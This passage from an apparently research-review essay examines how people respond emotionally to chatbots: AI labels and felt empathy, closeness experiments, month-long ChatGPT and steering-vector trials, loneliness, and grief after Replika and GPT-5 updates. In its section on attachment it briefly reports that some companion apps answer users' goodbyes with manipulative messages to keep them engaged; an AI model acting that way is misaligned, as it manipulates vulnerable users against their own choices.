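A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, gives the averages from the researchers' public data. Replies that Bing wrote averaged 5.74, and replies that people wrote averaged 5.17. Replies labeled as AI averaged 5.13, and replies labeled as human averaged 5.81, a difference of *d* = 0.49.

The label made almost exactly the same difference whoever had written the reply, so we can estimate the average rating in each of the four groups. Starting from the overall average of about 5.47, add 0.29 for Bing's words or subtract 0.29 for human words, which is half the difference between the two. Then add 0.34 for the human label or subtract 0.34 for the AI label, which is again half the difference.

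| Approximate average for feeling heard, from 1 to 7 | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Bing wrote the reply | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| A person wrote the reply | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The two groups given truthful labels felt about equally heard (5.4 and 5.5). *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes the result the same way. Bing's better wording made up for the label. Bing gave more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than the human writers, who talked more about their own experiences. But those writers were strangers in an online study, and a close friend or a counsellor might have done better.

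Everyone in the "AI" column believed that a machine had answered them, yet they felt more heard when the reply was better. If the label had made them dismiss whatever they read, Bing's replies and the human ones would have scored the same in that column. This is good evidence that people who know they are talking to a machine still respond to what it writes. It is less clear how much their feelings changed, because nobody received an indifferent reply, or no reply, for comparison.

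### The same replies under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by a language model. Some were told that a person had written it, and others that an AI had.

People who believed a human wrote the replies found them more empathic and supportive. They also reported more positive and fewer negative feelings, so the label affected their feelings as well as their opinion of the writer. The result held for short and long replies, for different delays and for several language models.

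Some people in the "human" groups suspected, without being prompted, that the writer had used AI. The more they suspected this, the less empathy and support they perceived. This suspicion may have hidden part of the label's effect. But a reply that failed to move people may also have led them to suspect AI.

The AI label affected some parts of empathy more than others. In one set of studies, Rubin's team instructed the model to focus on understanding the person's feelings, on sharing them, or on caring about the person. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that showed understanding scored almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI, but people rated the sharing and caring replies lower when they thought an AI had written them.

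The researchers also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, and some did so merely to have a human read their story, without getting any reply. Those who waited expected a human to understand them better, care more and make them less lonely. This is evidence of what people want and expect, which can differ from how they respond once they have read a reply. (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes the same mismatch in its title, and people who choose a machine for themselves may respond differently from those who have one assigned to them.)

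### Becoming close to a partner in fifteen minutes

Feeling close to someone usually takes more than one reply. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 German university students in total. Both used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers.

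The partner's answers were prepared in advance. Six students had answered the questions in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, had produced another six sets of answers by inventing 25-year-old students and answering as them. The researchers added short random waits to make the exchange seem live. Each participant answered three introductory questions and then eight main ones, and read the partner's answer after each. Before and after the main questions, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to increasing degrees.

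In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. Half answered small-talk questions, and half answered deeper ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

| Average closeness afterwards, from 1 to 9 | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |

The AI's advantage in deep talk was statistically significant (*d* ≈ 0.36), but the human advantage in small talk was not. The researchers had predicted that humans would do better, especially in deep talk.

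The researchers suggest that the AI did well because it disclosed more. Its deep-talk answers scored 38.0 on a count of words about the self, emotions and other people, compared with 32.3 for the human answers. People felt closer to partners with higher scores and used slightly more of these words themselves. This explanation makes sense, since a real student has reasons not to tell a stranger too much that don't apply to an invented one. But the study used only twelve sets of answers, and they may have differed in other ways that made people feel close, such as how well they were written.

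Everyone in this study believed their partner was human, so it can't show how people respond when they know they are talking to an AI. The second study therefore added 170 people who were told that their partner was an AI, and compared them with the 164 people from the first study who had answered the deep questions. In each group, half read the human answers and half read the AI ones.

Closeness averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label, a standardised difference (*d*) of about 0.24, with a plausible range of roughly 0.03 to 0.46. But closeness rose during the conversation under both labels, by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 with the human label. The rise with the AI label was about 85 per cent of the rise with the human label.

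If we subtract each rise from the final score, people with the AI label started at about 2.7 and people with the human label at about 3.0. More than half of the final gap therefore existed before they reached the first deep question. The two rises differ by only 0.18 points, with a plausible range of about −0.1 to 0.45, so it isn't certain that the label slowed the growth of closeness at all. It may mostly have made people begin from further away. (Kleinert and colleagues deliberately based their main comparison on the final scores, because the starting scores already include people's attitudes to AI, which they wanted to study.)

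Some of the rise in closeness may come simply from answering questions alongside someone, almost regardless of who it is. No group spent the fifteen minutes without a partner, and in the first study even small talk with the AI's invented students raised closeness by about one point.

The length of people's answers may help explain the remaining gap. People wrote about 182 words in total to a supposed AI and 198 to a supposed human, although their answers were just as personal. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation, and people who wrote more also felt closer. People also wrote less to a supposed program in the desert survival task. However, people may write less because they feel less close, rather than the other way round.

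The paper's full title states that AI does better than humans "only when labelled as human". This fits the averages under the AI label, which were about 3.7 for both AI and human answers. But "only" requires the AI's advantage to be reliably smaller under the AI label than under the human label, and that difference was not significant. In Yin's study, Bing's advantage was just as large under the AI label.

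### A dating profile and advice about a break-up

Two other teams concluded that the label mattered little. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) told people in Germany and Canada that they were testing a matchmaking algorithm. Participants answered ten personal questions and then read the answers of their "perfect match", described as either a person or an AI. ChatGPT had written the answers in both cases.

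In the 2025 preprint *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, the analysis covered 307 people. On a seven-point version of the circles, closeness to the match averaged 4.11 when it was labelled human and 3.85 when it was labelled AI. Interest in love, friendship or sex with the match averaged 3.17 out of 5 under the human label and 3.00 under the AI label. Szczuka and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on either measure, and concluded that people respond to the quality of the text whatever its source.

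Their analysis could easily have hidden an effect of the label, though, because it adjusted for how much people liked the answers, which they had rated after learning who their match was. People liked the same answers less when they thought an AI had written them (5.09 against 5.39, a *d* of about 0.27). An extra point of liking went with about one extra point of closeness, so this difference of 0.30 would be enough to produce the whole closeness gap of 0.26. The adjustment therefore removed the main way the label could have affected closeness.

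Without the adjustment, the *d* for closeness is about 0.16, with a plausible range of roughly −0.06 to 0.39. That range includes both no penalty and the penalty Kleinert and colleagues found. If the true *d* were 0.25, a study of this size would miss it about four times in ten.

The researchers also removed 192 people, more than a third of those they recruited, for wrongly identifying their match as human or AI. This probably made the gap look larger, since how much people liked the profile may have influenced their answer. The gap was still small, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

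In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) studied 100 texts giving advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote 50 of them and GPT-4 wrote the other 50. In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from humans, told others that it came from AI, and told the rest nothing about its source. Each participant then rated five texts.

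| Average rating of quality, from 1 to 5 | Labelled "AI" | No label | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote the advice | 3.91 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| A person wrote the advice | 3.52 | 3.60 | 3.64 |

GPT-4's advice was clearly more popular under every label. The label had no significant effect on how people rated the advice for quality or for any of three kinds of empathy. But 288 of the 931 participants (30.9 per cent) could not correctly recall their instructions at the end. The researchers excluded them, but if so many people forgot the label or never took it in, the others probably weren't thinking about it much either.

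The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 500 people in the final analysis, in which every page repeated the label beside a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of quality from 3.91 to 3.60 (*d* = 0.26). It also lowered ratings of how likely the author seemed to have felt similar emotions, from 3.41 to 3.08. The label did not significantly affect whether the author seemed to recognise the friend's feelings or seemed motivated to help.

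Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI is limited, but this conclusion depends partly on their strict threshold. They counted an effect only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 1% of the time, whereas most psychologists accept 5%. By the usual standard, the second experiment found a penalty on all four ratings, and the first found an effect of the label on quality ratings. The penalties are small, but the experiments are better evidence of a small penalty than of none.

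### When the AI label helps

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) found a benefit from the AI label. In the first study, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop because of a traffic jam, and listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude to them. They then wrote about the incident to a supposed colleague or a supposed AI system, and everyone heard the same supportive message in reply.

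People who thought the support came from an AI felt less anxious afterwards than people who thought it came from a colleague (3.19 against 3.73 out of 5, *d* = 0.57). They also felt less stressed and less upset, and worried less about what their supporter thought of them. A second study, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline to test whether people were only embarrassed in front of a colleague. The stranger did no better than the colleague, and people again felt better with the AI label (*d* = 0.23 to 0.30, depending on the feeling).

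This agrees with the interviews with Ellie, in which people feared judgement less when they thought a computer was in control. It is also direct evidence of how people felt, rather than of what they thought of the supporter. But the rude supervisor was imaginary, and people can more easily be relaxed about a machine's support when nothing is really wrong.

Later studies used real problems. In one, 448 people described a bad encounter and got a single message from either a real person or a chatbot. Those who got the chatbot's message feared judgement less, but the two groups did not differ in anxiety, stress or negative feelings. The messages differed in wording as well as label, so the quality of the replies could have hidden a benefit.

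In another study, 294 people discussed a bad encounter at length with the same chatbot, which some believed was a trained hotline worker. Those who knew it was an AI were more confident that such support could make them feel better after bad encounters (3.00 against 2.59 out of 5). The chatbot's empathy also exceeded their expectations by more than it did for those who thought it was human. But people expect little empathy from a machine, so their expectations are easier to exceed, and they may still think a person would have been warmer.

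The human label may also have lowered ratings in that study. Raveendhran and Foulk kept every participant, including those who doubted that they were talking to a person. A hotline worker who produces polished paragraphs within seconds may seem like a fraud, and people who felt cheated would give low ratings. The studies with the recorded message avoid this problem, so they are the better evidence that an AI label can help.

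### Why the results disagree

The difference between reading a machine's words and conversing with it doesn't explain the results well. The largest penalty for which there are figures comes from Yin's study, in which people read a single reply, but studies of live chats have found effects in every direction. Ho found that talking about feelings helped people equally under both labels, and Raveendhran and Foulk found higher ratings with the AI label. In the research covered by PsyPost, people found a chatbot more comforting when it was introduced as human, although most suspected that both their partners were chatbots.

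It may matter more whether the words are about the reader. Yin's participants read replies about their own troubles, while Festor's judged advice given to somebody else. People have less reason to mind insincere sympathy when it is meant for a stranger. Nobody has tested this by giving the same replies, under both labels, to the people who asked for them and to outsiders.

Weak labels explain part of the disagreement. Festor's two experiments are the best evidence, because they used the same texts but the second made the label more prominent. The label's effect on quality ratings rose from about *d* = 0.15 to 0.26, though some of the increase may be chance because the participants also differed. Festor's team chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, which may have made an AI label hard to believe.

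The effect of an AI label seems to depend most on which kind of response researchers ask about. In Yin's study, the label lowered people's sense of connection with the writer by 0.93 points, but lowered their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. Rubin's team found hardly any penalty for replies that showed understanding. Similarly, in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), an AI label made medical advice seem less empathic (*d* = 0.27) and less reliable (*d* = 0.28), but no harder to understand. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as the work of an AI alone.

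So people seem to judge the text much the same under either label, but judge its supposed author differently. Some of that difference is accurate, as with ratings of social presence. Festor asked, among other things, whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions to the friend, and a reader could give software a low rating on that question and still be moved by the advice. Rubin's finding on positive and negative emotions is more convincing evidence of a real loss, whether the loss occurs because people think a machine cannot care or because its sympathy looks like pretence.

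The type of request may explain why Raveendhran and Foulk found a benefit. Someone whose boss has just told them off may mostly want to avoid further judgement, and talking to a machine helps with that. Someone who wants company, or wants another person to share their grief, is asking for something people doubt a machine can give. This would also explain why the label lowered closeness in Kleinert's study, where the aim was to get to know the partner. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. A proper test would give the same people, with the same problem, either a reason to fear judgement or a reason to want company.

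### The size of the penalty

The table gives the effect of the AI label in each study, either as published or calculated from the averages. A positive number means people responded less well under the AI label.

| Study | What people rated | Penalty (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Feeling heard | 0.49 |
| Reis and colleagues | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, prominent label | Quality of advice | 0.26 |
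| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to the partner | 0.24 |
| Szczuka and colleagues | Closeness to the match | 0.16 |
| Festor and colleagues, weak label | Quality of advice | 0.15 |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, second study | Negative feelings after support | −0.23 |

An AI label usually lowers people's ratings of a reply, or of their closeness to a partner, by about 0.15 to 0.5 standard deviations, and most often by about 0.25. At 0.25, about four in ten people who see the AI label still respond more strongly than the average person who sees the human label, compared with five in ten if the label had no effect. When people fear being judged, the penalty can disappear or become a benefit.

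People's emotional response to a partner labelled as AI is generally larger than the reduction caused by the label. In Kleinert's second study, closeness under the AI label rose by a little over half of the spread in the scores, about twice the final gap between the labels. This comparison may overstate the AI's effect, since some of that rise might have happened with any partner.

We can compare the quality of the words with the label more fairly, because researchers randomly varied both in the same experiment. In Yin's study, the wording and the label mattered about equally. Bing's wording raised ratings by 0.57 points, and the AI label lowered them by 0.68. In Festor's second experiment, the wording had about twice as large an effect as the label (*d* = 0.53 against 0.26).

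The effect of wording can be larger still. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) asked 431 people to imagine receiving an abusive comment on social media and to read three supportive replies. They felt more heard by GPT-4o's replies (5.43 out of 7) than by those of ordinary people (4.39) or mental health professionals (4.15). These differences (*d* = 0.66 and 0.82) are larger than most of the penalties in the table. But participants did not know who had written the replies, so an AI label might have reduced this advantage.

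Good wording can more than make up for the AI label, even when readers know who wrote the advice. In Festor's first experiment, GPT-4's advice labeled as AI scored 3.91 for quality, while human advice labeled as human scored 3.64. The human writers were again ordinary participants, writing to an imaginary friend about a relationship they knew only from a few details. Someone who knew both partners might have given better advice.

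## Does the response last when people choose the machine and keep using it?

Most of the experiments on AI labels assigned people a partner and ended within an hour. Real users usually choose a chatbot themselves and come back to it. An AI label may matter less to people who wanted to talk to a machine, and the pleasure of a first conversation may fade with repeated use.

### Asking for one listener and getting another

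In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants in the United States to think of an emotional experience from the past month. Participants rated what they would expect from telling a chatbot about it and from telling a human stranger, then said which they would rather talk to. To separate the partner people wanted from the one they got, the researchers assigned each participant a chatbot or a human at random and truthfully told them which it was. The two then exchanged text messages for five minutes.

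The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the chatbot and then with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The human listeners were other participants, who received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic as the chatbot did. The analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience, 529 with a chatbot and 415 with a person.

About two-thirds of them had asked for the AI. On a seven-point scale, they expected a stranger to be nearly two points more judgemental than a chatbot and about equally supportive. People who asked for a human expected no difference in judgement, but they expected the human to be over two points more supportive. So the fear of judgement seen in the interviews with Ellie may be strong in some people and nearly absent in others, and those who feel it tend to choose the machine when they can.

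People who had asked for the AI were more satisfied when they got it than when they got a person, by 1.22 points out of 7. They also enjoyed the conversation more (by 1.09 points) and found their partner more empathic. Among people who had asked for a human, the chatbot did not score significantly higher than the human for empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue. But they were still more satisfied with the chatbot, by about half a point (plausible range 0.12 to 0.92), so the "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong.

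The chatbot's wording doesn't seem to explain this. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the chatbot's replies for empathy, and the scores were the same whether or not people had asked for an AI.

The researchers randomised which partner people got but not which one they chose, so we can't conclude that choosing a chatbot makes its support work better. If getting the partner they asked for were enough to make people happier, those who asked for a human and got one would have been happier than those who asked for a chatbot and got a human, but they were not. More likely, some people enjoy talking to chatbots more than others do, and know this about themselves.

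The human listeners were also a weak comparison, because they were strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, while the chatbots wrote about 57. The researchers excluded many more people from the human groups than from the chatbot groups, mostly because a partner dropped out, the software failed or someone sent too few messages. They report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference to the results.

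### What one conversation does to the next choice

Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about their next emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to a chatbot, 70.1 per cent chose the AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared both among people who had originally asked for an AI and among those who had asked for a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had first asked for a human.

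The size of each group in the paper also shows how many people had asked for an AI before the conversation.

| Partner they got | Asked for an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

People who talked to a chatbot barely changed their preference overall, while those who talked to a stranger shifted a long way towards preferring humans, so most of the gap seems to come from the human conversations. These changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. The shift towards humans may be because people found the stranger 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. The chatbot also exceeded expectations, by 1.07 points for emotional support, but many of the people who talked to it had already wanted an AI.

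The experiment shows that the partner people happen to get affects whom they choose next. It is weaker evidence that five minutes with a chatbot makes people less likely to choose a human, because five minutes with a human shifted their choices toward humans at least as strongly.

### Choosing the human and preferring the AI's reply

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) found the opposite preference. In three of its four studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then received a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time.

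Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points out of 7 in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. When the researchers used human replies that other people had picked for quality or that crisis responders had written, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. So most of the original gap reflected how well the humans wrote.

In the fourth study, people described six troubles and successes from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a person or from ChatGPT. Several hours later they read up to two replies, each from the source they had chosen. As before, they picked a human more often (58.4 per cent of the time) but rated the AI's replies 0.26 points higher for both empathy and feeling heard.

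However, participants only received replies from the source they had chosen. If people keep their hardest problems for humans, the human writers had harder problems to answer, and this alone could produce a gap of a quarter of a point. Shi's study avoids this problem by assigning people at random, and in that study the people who wanted a human did not find the chatbot significantly more empathic.

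Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, although they knew which was which. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may see effort in a text that took none. Apparently, people don't always discount words for being easy to produce, even when they know a machine wrote them.

Most people chose the human here, whereas most of Shi's participants chose the AI. Shi and colleagues point out a difference that may explain this: Wenger's participants only received a message, while theirs expected a live conversation, in which a stranger's judgement is harder to ignore. Wenger's participants also chose up to 20 times in a row, and some may have switched decks out of curiosity. In the second study, a person's choice on one occasion barely predicted their choice on another. Neither experiment offered a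 friend or a therapist, the usual alternative for many people.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab worked with OpenAI to run the largest trial of ordinary ChatGPT use, which followed 981 people for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported most of the results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The fourth study in Shi's paper covers the same trial and participants and adds an analysis of whom they preferred to talk to, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

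Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. The rest talked about whatever they liked.

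On average, people were slightly less lonely after the four weeks but spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused the same changes.

Comparisons between conditions are more informative, but the differences were tiny. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than people who could choose any topic, by about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. They also became slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which the researchers measured with questions about needing it and feeling distressed without it. Dependence was already low after the first week, averaging 1.45 out of 5.

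People who used a voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the researchers adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT. But the voices themselves had made people use it longer (about six minutes a day with the expressive voice, against four with text), and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. The adjustment may therefore make the voices look better than they were.

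The most quoted result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. But they weren't assigned to spend more time with it. Someone whose month is going badly may talk to a chatbot more, and the trial can't separate this from any harm the chatting does.

The trial gives clearer evidence about preferences. Participants said at the start and end whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one answer.

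| Would choose, for personal issues | Personal topics | Free choice | Impersonal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, at the start | 31.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% |
| AI, after 28 days | 43.2% | 34.4% | 19.0% |
| A human, at the start | 82.6% | 80.5% | 83.1% |
| A human, after 28 days | 72.3% | 75.1% | 81.6% |

Talking to ChatGPT about personal subjects for a month made people more willing to confide in it, while talking about impersonal ones did not. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that the kind of conversation caused the change. The comparison also goes further than the question Shi's team asked after five minutes, because the human option here could include friends and family.

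The groups already differed at the start, however, at 31.6 and 20.2 per cent. With about 330 people in each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Exclusions may have caused it, as the analysis covers fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and many of the others dropped out or missed too many daily tasks. The researchers adjusted for people's starting preferences, which deals with part of the problem, but people who got bored with ChatGPT or disliked it are probably missing from the results.

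Far more people chose a human than an AI after the month, even in the group with personal topics. For most of them, the chatbot seems to have become an extra option rather than a replacement for people.

### A month with a warmer or a colder chatbot

ChatGPT's general manner was much the same for everyone who typed to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a language model's manner, as Skowron's team had done with the bartender, but over a month. They had 2,028 adults, representative of the British population, talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

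The researchers changed the model's manner with a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with friendly, relationship-building replies. Adding this pattern while the model was writing made it warmer, and subtracting it made it more formal. The researchers made five versions this way, ranging from one that joked, confided and claimed to have feelings to one that was formal and distant. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

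In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as the warm versions became less engaging and people grew to like the cold ones more. The warm versions also improved people's mood more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Part of the emotional response to a friendly machine therefore wears off. This fits Heyselaar's argument about novelty better than the theory that people respond to machines automatically. But the gap had not closed after 20 conversations, and a month is too short to show whether it would.

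Other responses grew, including the sadness people felt when their conversations ended, which they rated each week. It increased with every version of the chatbot, though somewhat faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. In a separate study, in which 1,506 people talked to the model only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. People who had used the warm versions for a month were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points out of 100.

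Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which can also occur in addiction, when people crave something they no longer enjoy much. By their count, 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

This warning is important but easy to overstate. The categories depend on whether each person's ratings rose or fell over the month, so they may include people whose feelings barely changed. Sadness that something is ending is also a mild form of wanting, which people feel about holidays and television series. The largest group, 45 per cent, came to both like and want the AI more.

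The warm versions made no detectable difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The plausible range was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so this study, unlike the small bartender studies, was large enough to rule out anything but a tiny effect. The warm versions did not noticeably reduce loneliness or improve social contact either. These comparisons are between warm and cold chatbots, so they don't show how people would have fared without a chatbot.

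The second-warmest version of the model was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to engagement or attachment.

After a month of use, belief in AI consciousness was also about 5 points higher, out of 100, among people who had used the warm versions. A single conversation had no such effect. Most people still did not think AI was truly conscious, and they saw it as more of a tool than a friend.

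### Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Many people use companion chatbots because they are lonely. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues have measured people's loneliness before and after they chat with one. In short experiments of this kind, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a summary on an app maker's website.

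A two-week randomised trial was less encouraging. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups. One group texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, one chatted daily with an AI companion that the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, and one wrote a sentence a day in a private journal. Only the students who texted with a person felt less lonely afterwards, and the AI companion did no better than the journal.

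Unlike the month-long trials, this trial included a group that did not use a chatbot. With about 100 students in each group, it could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The human partners were fellow first-year students, so texting them may have helped because it led, or might lead, to an in-person friendship, which a chatbot could not offer.

The short experiments and the two-week trial can both be right. Someone may feel less lonely for an hour after a pleasant chat and still answer a questionnaire about their life in general much as they did before. Similarly, Kirk's participants were in a better mood straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but their wellbeing was no better after a month.

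Studies of people who chose to use companion chatbots often find worse results, but the results are harder to interpret. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and more loneliness predicted heavier use. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports research led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford University in which the users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest wellbeing. The association was strongest among people with the fewest others to talk to.

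SmarterArticles takes this to mean that confiding in a machine works "in the wrong direction". A simpler explanation also fits the data, which is that unhappy people have more to confide. DIGIT, a technology news site, describes what appears to be the same research, on more than 1,000 users of the companion service Character.AI. It reports that people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for company. If isolation both leads people to confide in chatbots and makes them unhappy, confiding and unhappiness will be correlated even if confiding does no harm.

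In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, researchers at Aalto University used social media data to try to get closer to cause and effect. Their study was a quasi-experiment, which imitates random assignment without actually assigning people at random. They too found signs of comfort alongside possible distress later, and stressed that the effects depend heavily on the situation.

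### Grief over a software update

Companies sometimes change a chatbot's personality suddenly, and some users react as if they had lost someone. Users don't choose when this happens, so studying these updates is closer to running an experiment than comparing heavy and light users is.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika suddenly stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that the change led customers to feel their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this way were more likely to mourn.

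De Freitas later compared this event with OpenAI's switch in August 2025 from its older models to GPT-5, which many users found colder. His team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and about 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

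These people were grieving over a software update, so they almost certainly knew they were dealing with software. Their posts are among the most vivid evidence that knowing this doesn't prevent strong feelings.

These Reddit posts are poor evidence of how common such feelings are. People who post about a chatbot there probably like it more than most users do, as De Freitas acknowledges. The percentages are also shares of posts, not of people. If a forum has 100 posts, 13 of them negative, another 40 negative posts would raise the negative share to 38 per cent, and a small number of upset users could write all 40. Some Replika customers had also paid for a feature that the company then removed, so an angry post is not necessarily a sign of grief.

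Still, ordinary dissatisfaction with a product does not explain why people described their chatbot as someone who had gone. The reaction was also stronger for Replika, a chatbot sold for companionship, than for a general assistant, as we would expect if losing a relationship mattered and not just losing a feature.

### Attachment, addiction or something milder?

Some researchers write about attachment or addiction to AI. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* cites work that compares generative AI addiction to social media addiction, and describes people who feel "incomplete" when they cannot use an AI system.

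A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan (2026) summarises in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can be meaningful to the people who have them, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

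The disagreement is partly about words. In everyday speech, a person who is sad to lose a chatbot is attached to it. Psychologists usually use "attachment" to mean a lasting bond with a particular individual whom the person turns to for safety when distressed and cannot easily replace. Addiction usually means that someone has lost control of a habit and continues it even though it is harming them. Using a chatbot every day is not enough to show addiction, especially as some companion apps respond to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages to stop them leaving.

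By these standards, the randomised trials support the reviewers. Fang's participants reported very little dependence. Kirk's became somewhat sadder at parting, but using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one did not harm their wellbeing, and the researchers think displacement of better activities describes the effect better than severe dependency does. But participants in both trials came from the general population and were asked to use the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, so a serious problem that affects one user in a hundred, or that takes a year to develop, could easily have gone undetected.

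The posts about Replika come closer to attachment in the psychologists' sense, because the users mourned a particular companion even though a working chatbot was still available. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes treating difficulty in adapting to such a loss as a separate problem from general reliance on AI, though it describes this as "not an established syndrome". Researchers could test the idea by following the same users from before an update until months after it. If some users remain distressed long after others have adapted, and how much they relied on AI in general before the update does not predict who they are, then the bond with a particular chatbot would be causing harm of its own.

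## Do bodies and behaviour confirm what people report?

Much of the evidence that people respond emotionally to chatbots comes from asking them how they feel, and there are good reasons to distrust the answers. Asking people how far a conversation changed their feelings implies that it should have, and some will report a small change just to be helpful. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Any excitement they report may come only from the novelty of a talking machine. Questionnaires can also understate emotion, because people often find it strange to report emotions about a robot, as the 2013 news article *Humans feel empathy for robots* points out.

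Researchers can make the hypothesis harder to guess by showing each person only one version of the machine, as Rubin's team did with its labels, or by using a cover story or indirect questions. To account for the effect of novelty, they can follow people for weeks or compare newcomers with people who already know the machine. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (2019) reports brain scans of 26 people taken before and after they spent a week with a social robot at home.

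None of this helps if the questionnaire itself produces the answer. To check for that, researchers need to measure something else, such as how long someone hesitates or how much their hands sweat. They also need more than one measure, because the ratings and the wording in Skowron's two-minute chats supported opposite conclusions.

### Electric shocks for a virtual woman

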